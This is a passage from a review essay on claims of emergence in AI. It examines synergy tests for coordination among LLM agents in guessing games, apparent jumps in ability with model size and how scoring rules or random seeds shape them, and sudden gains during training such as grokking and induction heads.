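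| Identity shuffle: A and B trade guesses in rounds 2 and 4 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 9, 3, 7, 5 | 11, 11, 11, 11 |
| Time shift: B's guesses move one round later, and the last becomes the first | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 9, 8, 7 | 8, 12, 12, 12 |
| Block shuffle: rounds 3 and 4 come before rounds 1 and 2 | 4, 5, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 9, 8 | 11, 11, 11, 11 |

The identity shuffle keeps what the group did in each round but breaks the link between an agent and its guesses, so lasting roles disappear. The time shift keeps each agent's own history but breaks the alignment between agents, so one agent no longer compensates for another. The block shuffle keeps both the identities and the alignment within each round but breaks the order of the rounds, although with blocks of two rounds, about half of the round-to-round transitions survive.

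Riedl's main text describes the alignment test as a time shift that preserves each agent's own dynamics, but the appendix describes moving all the agents' rounds together in blocks, and the reported results use block shuffles. The difference matters if agents just tend to repeat their own last guess. A time shift would leave their score about the same, so the test would correctly find no coordination. But a block shuffle would weaken the link between successive rounds and lower the score, so the real game would look coordinated. Riedl also removed steady trends from each agent's guesses and, in a separate check, subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a plain binary search, but neither step removes every habit that makes an individual agent predictable.

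A more direct null model would give each agent the feedback from a different group with the same target. Each agent would keep its persona, habits and way of responding to feedback, but its guesses could no longer affect the feedback it received. If groups assembled from such agents scored as high as real groups, mutual adjustment would not explain the scores.

### Few significant games, one significant total

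On the practical criterion, 21 of the 600 games (3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the about 30 games (5%) expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined all the p-values using Fisher's method, the result was highly significant (p < 10^-16), both overall and in each condition.

Both results can be right because Fisher's method uses every p-value, not just those below 0.05. It adds up -ln p, which averages 1 if the null model is correct. A p-value of 0.05 contributes 3.0, while 0.2 contributes 1.6 and 0.9 contributes 0.1. If a hundred games each had p = 0.2, none would be significant, but their combined p-value would be about one in ten million.

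For 600 games, a combined p-value of 10^-16 requires an average contribution of about 1.37 per game. Even if the 21 lowest p-values were all around 0.005, close to the minimum that 200 shuffles normally allow, the other 579 games would have to contribute about 1.23 each on average. P-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 1 would contribute only 0.84 on average. So the result fits a weak effect across many groups, each of which played too few rounds to show it clearly.

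The significant total may also have a technical explanation. If none of the shuffled games matches the real score, a program may record a p-value of zero. Since -ln 0 is infinite, one such game would make the total significant whatever the others showed. Very short games cause a related problem. A game of two rounds is a single block, so every shuffle is identical to the original and the p-value depends entirely on how the program counts ties. Riedl does not report how the analysis handled these cases. A histogram of the 600 p-values would show whether a few extreme values or many mildly low ones produced the result.

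The share of p-values below 0.05 is not very informative by itself. It was 3.3% for groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value for the Llama groups was 1.

A significant total means that the null model fails for at least one group. It doesn't mean that a typical group coordinates, and the test could not reliably identify the groups that do. The null model could also fail for reasons other than coordination. If block shuffles remove individual habits along with coordination, most groups will score slightly above their shuffled versions even if they don't coordinate, and across six hundred groups these small errors can add up to a significant total.

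Riedl also subtracted each group's median shuffled score from its real score. With trends removed, the typical difference was positive but small, at 0.07 bits, and at least a quarter of the groups scored below their shuffles. The largest difference was 4.9 bits. A signal with two levels can carry at most 1 bit about its next value, so at least 3.9 of those bits must have come from members carrying less information in the real game than in the shuffled ones. That looks more like estimation error in a short game than teamwork.

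### Results that depend on the null model

A second test, called emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses as predictors of both agents' next guesses. The result was individually significant in 32% of games, far more than chance would produce. But habits can also register as synergy in this test. If two agents each keep repeating the result of their own coin toss, each agent's current guess gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next guesses, and together they give 2. The common rule for redundancy counts one of those bits as redundant, even though the coins are unrelated, and the other as synergy.

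In the think-about-others condition, 18% of games were significant, compared with 37% in the plain condition and 44% in the persona condition. The think-about-others condition's typical score was only marginally above that of its shuffles (p = 0.099). In the summary, Riedl nevertheless credits this condition with "strong, sustained emergence capacity".

As a further check, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. With trends removed, the plain and persona groups passed and the think-about-others groups failed (p = 0.99). With the binary-search agents' behaviour subtracted instead, only the think-about-others groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this the stricter null model and concludes that only these groups had complementary structure. The argument for that null model is reasonable, but a single p-value of 0.025 is weak support when another reasonable analysis reverses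 the result.

The evidence that agents differed from one another is stronger. More groups showed lasting differences in how high agents guessed, or in how their guesses changed over time, when agents had personas, and still more did with the instruction to think about others. The prompts partly called for these differences, since they gave each agent a different character and, in the last condition, suggested that agents might take roles such as guessing higher or lower. Differences between agents also don't guarantee that a group plays well. Between 80% and 92% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups had significant differences between agents, but these groups won only 5.5% to 14% of their games.

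### Links to success

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this as a sign that groups need both a shared goal and complementary contributions. The analysis measured synergy over the first ten rounds, so it excluded the 23% of games that ended earlier and reweighted the rest to compensate. The study did not assign synergy at random, so something else about a game could have affected both its synergy and its outcome.

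Riedl then tested whether the think-about-others prompt improved success by increasing synergy. The estimated gain through this route was about 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7 (p = 0.053). This evidence is marginal, and the prompt's total effect on success, which includes this gain, was not significant.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in a similar game. In one version, players learned exactly how far off their total was. In groups of 10 to 17 people, 19% of players kept the same guess for an entire game, so fewer players had to coordinate. No language-model player did this. The models also tended to overcorrect, changing their total by an average of 1.39 for each unit of error, compared with 0.77 for people. Mixing different models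 in a group did not help, and neither did telling agents to develop consistent roles.

Agents sometimes did better than people. When players got only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, small groups of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning needed 6.7 rounds on average, while people needed 9.3.

Maini and colleagues then trained a Qwen model by rewarding it for keeping its guess and giving a sensible reason. The rate at which it did so rose during training from almost zero to nearly 100%. Groups with intermediate rates often solved the most games. Because the researchers changed the behaviour themselves, this is better evidence of what helps a group than a correlation between synergy and success. A player that keeps its guess makes the task easier for the others, whether or not it has thought about them.

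### Does emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They object that researchers use "synergy" to mean many different things, so claims about it can't be compared or refuted. A team may do well because one member knows the answer, or because several members know the same thing. Information decomposition distinguishes both cases from synergy, in which the information exists only in the combination of members.

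Riedl and Rosas apply their definition of synergy to people working with an AI. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Riedl and Rosas count the improvement as synergy even if the AI only prompted a person to recall something they already knew, because that knowledge was missing from the person's solo answers. This is consistent with their definition, but anyone asking whether the pair has a new ability would want to distinguish recalling an answer from working one out.

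Even the total of two independent coin tosses also meets the requirement, because the coins together provide 1.5 bits of information about the total and each alone provides only 0.5. A group total in the guessing game is a sum of the same kind. Riedl acknowledges that synergy occurs in simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. Riedl and Rosas recommend interventions, such as changing a prompt or removing a component, to support causal claims. In the particle model, Liardi and colleagues found that the synergistic share of information fell as two particles interacted more strongly. When they started the particles from randomized positions, the share rose as the interaction strengthened, at least over short periods.

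Researchers also disagree about how to measure synergy. Suppose an outcome is "yes" only when two coins both land heads. The common rule for redundancy gives 0.50 bits of synergy, while the method that Riedl and Rosas demonstrate gives 0.31. They accept that some of the properties researchers want from a measure are incompatible and that no measure is best for every purpose. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) are both about inconsistencies in the framework. The practical criterion doesn't require choosing a measure, as *Greater than the parts* (2021) points out, but Sas and colleagues' correction for redundancy does.

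Short records make synergy look larger than it is. With the simplest estimator, two agents that guessed high or low at random for ten rounds would appear to have roughly 0.3 bits of synergy, because chance patterns are easier to find in combinations of agents than in single agents. Smoothing and comparison with shuffled data reduce this error. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, so a study of ten agents must use pairs, triplets or summary scores.

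The amount of synergy depends on what counts as a part. If a researcher treats the two coins in the exclusive-or example as one component, the synergistic bit becomes ordinary information carried by a single part, although nothing about the coins has changed. Riedl and Rosas accept that their theory doesn't specify which parts, outcome or timescale to use, and ask researchers to justify their choices and report at least one alternative.

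## Sudden gains between small and large language models

Nobody in this dispute denies that large language models solve many problems that smaller ones could not. Researchers disagree about how to interpret graphs of a task's score against model size, which is usually counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On some of these graphs, the score stays near the level of guessing across several sizes and then rises steeply.

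Such a jump could have three explanations. Larger models may have an ability that smaller ones lack. They may just be more likely to acquire an ability that some smaller models also acquire. Or the scoring rule may have turned steady improvement into a jump.

The dispute began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the reason, but Google's PaLM, a much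 larger model of the same broad type, later beat chance.

### Scoring rules that create jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L. This gives a null model in which nothing improves suddenly:

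| Accuracy per token | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token answers fully right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fifty-token answers fully right | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

With fifty tokens, a model that gets nine tokens in ten right looks almost as incapable as one that gets eight in ten right.

The same calculation can be applied to real scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer needed four correct digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be about 32%, 53% and 95%. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen by 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 11 points per doubling between the last two, so its improvement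 would have slowed over the same range where accuracy on whole answers jumped from 8% to 80%.

A test with few questions makes the problem worse. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce a correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test. Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model earns full credit for a question as soon as it gives the right option the highest probability, even by a tiny margin.

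Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and performance then improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the null model predicts. But they had only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so they could not tell how performance changed between those sizes.

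"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those rules. In a more direct test on the LaMDA models, jumps seen with multiple-choice scoring disappeared with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

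### Jumps under finer scores

One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a user may see a sudden change in usefulness even if the model improved steadily. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far off. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 4,237 + 5,487 with 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

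Wei and colleagues had already compared scores with loss, which is lower when a model gives the right tokens higher probability. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss fell as small models got larger, while their scores stayed near chance. They thought the scoring method didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks that don't require long answers.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found sudden gains that still appeared when they used a different score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared each model's test results with its pretraining loss, the average loss on its general training text. On MMLU and three other tests, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the two multiple-choice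 tests they checked, the probability of the correct option also began to rise around that point. The Brier score had started improving earlier, though Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance.

This is good evidence of a threshold but not of a sudden jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2. Models of different sizes also did about equally well at the same loss, which weakens the link between the gains and model size. The many points on the graphs are successive snapshots of just three training runs. Another 28 smaller models, trained separately, never scored far above chance on these tests.

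Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report a more abrupt gain in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. With the mix held fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, while models above a certain size recalled more than 60% of the facts. The change was also visible in the loss.

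Gu and colleagues explain this as the result of allocating limited capacity to minimize loss. A small model lowers its overall loss more by learning common patterns in web text than by memorizing rare biographies. Once a model is large enough, using additional capacity to memorize the biographies lowers the loss more.

They also varied the share of biographies in the training data for models with 70 million parameters, using three seeds. Average recall was 0.8% when biographies made up 25% of the data, 27.5% at a share of 35%, and 58.1% at 45%. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 3.1 points, so luck can't explain the rise. The researchers don't report repeat runs with different seeds for the change with model size.

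### The same model trained hundreds of times

Most graphs of score against size show one training run per size. A single run can't show whether a small model failed because of its size or because of an unlucky seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of each model, changing only the seed:

| Skill | Models | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
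| Counting in sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 | Small models with 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Adding 40-digit numbers, after training on up to 35 digits | Small models with 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Answering MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, partly reset and retrained | 80 |
| Turning statements into questions | Small models with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

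(For the larger Qwen model, an appendix gives 20 runs per data mix for some of the results.)

In the addition task, none of the smallest models could handle the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually.

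There was also a real threshold at which successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers or, in a separate series, at a certain minimum width. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put it too high.

On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as models became wider. It dipped because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily fell, even though the successful runs kept getting better throughout.

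When MMLU examples made up a tenth of the retraining data, some of the smaller Qwen models scored near zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. The two groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to reply with one of the options at all, rather than in knowledge. With the same data, the larger model consistently scored around 25% or above.

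In the grammar task, the runs that failed had learned a different rule. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model should move "does" to the front, but these runs always moved the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". With three layers, most runs scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, runs applied one rule or the other more consistently, so most scored 100% and a few scored zero.

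Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the training data influence which ones the model learns. Early chance events would then matter much as early downloads did in the Music Lab. But unlike a hit song, a successful run has an ability that failed runs lack, adding longer numbers, and we can confirm this by testing each run on its own.

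### Could scoring create the two groups?

A scoring rule can make one broad group of runs look like two. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 - p), express a probability p on a scale without limits. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are spread evenly between -6 and 6 across runs. About 63% of the runs will then have an accuracy below 10% or above 90%, so a graph of accuracy will show two peaks. A graph of loss will show only one, near zero, because loss spreads out the poor runs that accuracy squeezes together.

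Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on the worst token in each answer. In the addition task, the runs still formed two groups. Loss also had more than one peak in the MMLU and grammar tasks, and on MMLU it showed groups of weak runs that were not visible in the accuracy scores. General training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 Qwen runs. So the seed had a large effect on whether a model acquired this particular skill, even though it barely changed how well the model predicted text overall.

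Hartigan's dip test is the usual test for two peaks. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A gap larger than chance would produce is evidence of more than one peak. For the smaller Qwen model with a tenth of MMLU data, the test gave p < 0.001.

The dip test can miss groups that overlap. In simulations in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two equal bell curves had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test reliably detected them, even with 31,000 points. With 80 runs, they would have to be further apart. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends also using the bimodality coefficient, and looking at the data if the two give conflicting results. Researchers should also test each model size separately, because combining small models that all fail with large ones that all succeed would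 produce two peaks even if seeds made no difference.

### How many runs are enough?

A simple null model shows how misleading one run per size can be. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five increasing sizes. A study trains one model at each size, and each model either learns the skill or doesn't. There are four ways to get a clean step from failure to success:

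- Only the largest model succeeds: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.085
- The two largest succeed: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.198
- The three largest succeed: also 0.198
- All but the smallest succeed: 0.085

Together these make up about 57% of studies, so most researchers would see a sharp threshold even though the probability rises steadily. If two studies both found a clean step, they would place it between the same two model sizes only 29% of the time.

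Three runs per size are often too few. At the size with a 30% chance of success, all three would fail about a third of the time. If the true rate is 10%, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Telling a success rate of 30% from one of 70% takes roughly 20 runs at each size, and telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests starting with about ten runs and using their spread to calculate how many more are needed.

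In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The seed made a difference at small sizes: on a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the small models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

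The skill also appeared at different points in training, and earlier on average in larger models. A "failed" run might therefore have succeeded with more training, and the success rate at a given size depends on when training stops.

### When retraining costs too much

No one will train a leading model 90 times. Even in research on smaller models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds for most of its small models and often only one to three for larger ones. It treats snapshots from the same run as repeated measurements of one model, so that many snapshots are not mistaken for many separate runs.

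Researchers can save compute by reusing existing runs, such as those in *PolyPythias* (2025), which offers ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They can also save compute by training many small models to find out whether a skill depends on luck, then a few larger ones to see whether the success rate keeps rising.

They can also reset the last attention layer and the output layer and then continue training, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen. This takes far less compute than starting again, but all the copies keep the rest of the same pretrained model, so the spread between them may differ from the spread between models trained from scratch.

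If even that is too expensive, researchers can at least measure the existing models more finely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure very low success rates by sampling answers until one passes. This distinguishes a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. It can expose a scoring effect, but it can't show how a model trained with another seed would have performed.

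### Telling the three claims apart

Finer scores and repeated runs give different results under each of the three claims:

| Claim | With a finer score | With many runs at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring effect | The jump becomes a steady rise | Runs of the same size get similar results |
| Changed probability | Successful and failed runs remain distinct | The share of successful runs rises gradually |
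| New ability | The jump remains | Almost no run succeeds below a certain size |

More than one claim can be true of the same task. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, a new ability became possible at a small model size, and the probability of acquiring it then rose gradually as model size increased.

The third claim also depends on how the models were trained. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model recalled only 0.4% of the facts, no better than guessing, when biographies made up a fifth of its data. When they kept that share but used only a quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared four times as often, recall rose to 23.5%, which shows that the model had been large enough to learn many of the facts. A skill that appears suddenly in larger models under one training recipe is therefore weak evidence that smaller models can't learn it. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which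 further training on a task made the jump appear at smaller sizes.

Recent surveys of many models don't settle the matter either. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six others, which found no sharp jumps. But if different kinds of model improve suddenly at different sizes, the average across all of them will still be smooth. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. The other 28 were irregular in different ways, with scores that jumped, fell with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend.

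By late 2026, few researchers could defend either original position in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still don't know which ones reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues favour a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that an ability should count as emergent only if researchers can identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against that standard.

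## Sudden gains within a single training run

A model's score often stays flat for a long stretch of training and then rises steeply. Strict scoring can create such a jump, just as it can between models of different sizes. But the same pattern also appears in smooth measures, and even a network with two weights can produce it.

### Feedback in gradient descent

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a second weight b, so its overall multiplier is u = ab. The correct multiplier is s, the strength of the feature, meaning how strongly the input predicts the answer. If the error is (s - ab)²/2, gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s - ab) and b at the rate a(s - ab). Each weight therefore changes slowly while the other is close to zero, because changing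 it then hardly affects the output.

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal. Then u = a², and its rate of change is 2a times that of a:

du/dt = 2u(s - u)

The factor u is positive feedback, since the more the unit has learned, the faster it learns. The factor (s - u) slows growth as the unit approaches the right answer. The solution is an S-curve, u = s/(1 + (s/u0 - 1)e^(-2st)), where u0 is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at time ln(s/u0 - 1)/(2s):

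| Strength s | Starting value u0 | Time to half height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 4.18 |

With s = 1, the climb from 10% to 90% of the final height takes about 2.2 units of time from either starting value. A smaller starting value lengthens the wait without slowing the rise, so a long wait followed by a quick rise needs no special explanation. A unit with only one weight, w, has no such feedback. It follows dw/dt = s - w, learns fastest at the beginning and reaches half its final height at time 0.69.

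Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for larger linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) explains that such a network learns several features along separate S-curves, with stronger features finishing sooner. Luck in the starting values can change that order. If the feature with strength 0.8 started at 0.01, it would reach half height at time 2.73, ahead of a feature with strength 1 that started at 0.001.

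In the marketplace, feedback lengthened an agent's record without improving its work. Here, feedback improves the ability itself, since a unit gives better answers when u is close to s than when u is close to zero. But a sharp curve is not evidence for or against competence, because feedback produces the same curve for a real ability and for a feature that predicts the answers only by coincidence in the training data.

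Large networks can behave similarly. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of image classifier with their outputs divided by a constant. When the constant was large, which resembles a small u0, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. The networks' internal features became better aligned with the task during the flat stretch.

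### Gradient starvation

In the linear network, a slow feature eventually catches up, but in a classifier, an early feature can stop others from developing, an effect researchers call gradient starvation.

With the usual training loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 - p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At p = 0.5, the push is 0.5. Once one feature has raised p to 0.99, the push is 0.01, so a second feature that would also have helped receives a signal fifty times weaker.

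Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They also proved that a simple nonlinear classifier learns along an S-curve, under strong assumptions such as classes that a straight line can separate. In their model, a class that makes up 80% of the data reaches a given accuracy about four times as fast as the other class. From some starting weights, the network never learns the task.

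*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two groups of points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both coordinates to separate the groups, and it learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate the groups, and the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't help, but a penalty on large outputs restored the curved boundary. The network was therefore capable of using both coordinates, and the data contained enough information for it to do so.

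Starvation can be useful if new data have the same dominant feature, because it keeps the network from learning accidental details. But if that feature is a shortcut that fails on new data, a sudden rise to perfect training accuracy may have prevented the network from learning the features it needed.

### Grokking

Grokking is a rise in accuracy on new examples long after a network has memorized its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied it in networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row is always equivalent to applying one of the 120. They trained each network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tested it on the other 8,640.

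The typical network memorized its training pairs within 390 steps but took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the test pairs. Across twenty seeds, the time to reach that test accuracy ranged from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. Guessing would give about 0.8% accuracy, and memorizing the training pairs does not directly help with new ones, so the late rise in test accuracy reflects a real ability.

Networks can acquire this ability without the delay. When Jeong and colleagues updated the weights after each small batch of examples instead of after the whole training set, the networks memorized and generalized at almost the same time. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

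A hidden progress measure is a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy and reveals progress while accuracy is flat. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Barak and colleagues. Nanda, Chan and colleagues applied it to grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network learned addition in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as on a clock face, by representing numbers as angles at a few "key frequencies" and combining the angles.

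The researchers then went back through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the error when they keep only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is the error when they remove them. Both changed continuously before accuracy on new examples jumped. The researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had analysed the finished network. *Two Speeds of Learning* proposes measures that don't require such an analysis, but acknowledges that they are harder to relate to the algorithm the network learned.

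Progress measures don't always give an early signal. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers had the same parity (both even or both odd). Restricted loss began to improve only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the ordinary test error did. Lin and Wang therefore looked for hidden change by briefly altering weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Early in the flat stretch, the size of the alteration had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Later, larger increases reliably made it generalize sooner and larger decreases delayed it.

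In one run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while accuracy was still at chance. The network didn't reach 95% accuracy until about epoch 9,600. But Lin and Wang selected runs for clear grokking, which was not typical. Of 1,000 training runs on this task, 177 finished with at least 95% accuracy, and 105 met all the selection criteria, which included a long flat stretch and a quick rise.

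A progress measure also needs a causal test, because many things change steadily before a jump, including the number of training steps. Jeong and colleagues could run one because they had calculated in advance which features the permutation task requires. These features occupy 16 of the 120 dimensions available for representing the inputs. When they confined a network to those 16 dimensions from the start, it reached 95% on the test pairs after about 150 steps, before it had finished memorizing the training pairs. Networks confined to 16 random dimensions could not even learn the training pairs.

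They also paused ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated the network's input representations towards the required dimensions, and resumed training. This made the networks generalize 2.4 times sooner. An equally large rotation towards random dimensions made them generalize only 1.1 times sooner. The random rotation is the null model because it disturbs the network without bringing it closer to the solution.

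A head start also seems to compound. Jeong and colleagues fitted an equation in which the delay falls as a power of the network's initial alignment with the required dimensions. The exponent ranged from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits, so doubling the alignment would cut the main part of the delay by a factor of 9 to 18. Fitted only to runs with a head start, the equation predicted that ordinary training would take 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the actual figure. They derived the equation by assuming that alignment grows in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1. The good fit supports the equation but doesn't establish that this feedback is the mechanism.

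Finally, the researchers trained networks whose inputs revealed only whether each permutation was even or odd. That leaves 60 equally likely answers for each pair, so these networks can get at most about one pair in sixty right. All ten got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. Any learner would fail without the missing information, so this result confirms what the task requires. The evidence about the cause of the delay comes from the rotations.

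### Induction heads

Attention heads in a language model assign weights to the earlier tokens in a text and gather information from those with high weights. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Peter Novak" and later "Peter", the head makes "Novak" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and argued that they are mainly responsible for models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

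In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested for induction heads by repeating a random sequence of up to 50 tokens. They recorded how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. A model can't have memorized a random sequence from its training data, so a head with a high score can copy from text the model has never seen.

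The rise was sudden but predictable. It began after about e^13.26/(B^0.37 × C^0.62) weight updates, where B is the number of text passages per update and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling C by about 35%. Predicted and observed onsets, expressed as amounts of training text, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

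The researchers also varied the share of training passages in which pairs of neighbouring tokens recurred. The heads grew more slowly when this share was lower, and at the lowest share they did not form at all. This supports the view that the models learn to copy because copying helps them predict repetitive text.

### Copying attention patterns from after the jump

Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tended to acquire skills earlier in training. They also examined the models' internals at the point when an ability appeared, using tasks such as copying a sequence, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. They dated an ability's onset to the first snapshot in which the model's most likely next token was correct.

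The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Baherwani and colleagues found earlier onsets in larger models while Aoyama and colleagues found that size makes no difference. An induction head can form before the model gives the right answer, because other parts of the model must also use the head's output. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, the models' prediction accuracy rose slightly later than the heads' scores. Some of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks probably also need more than an induction head.

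To find out what had changed at an onset, Baherwani and colleagues used a technique called patching:

1. They took the last snapshot before the ability appeared and the first one after it, and gave both the same text.
2. They recorded which tokens each attention head attended to in the later snapshot.
3. They ran the earlier snapshot again, replacing one head's attention pattern with the recorded one and leaving all the weights unchanged.
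4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer, and repeated the procedure for every head.
5. They patched the 16 most helpful heads together.

This restored most of the ability in the earlier snapshot. In the copying task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The earlier model could evidently use the right information once its attention was directed there, so the main obstacle had been learning where to attend.

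The test has two limits. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers chose heads that raised the probability of the right answer. Each main test also used a single text, and the 16 best heads for one text may not be the best for another. In the 410-million-parameter models, pairs of different copying texts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the mechanism is partly shared, but most of the chosen heads differed between texts.

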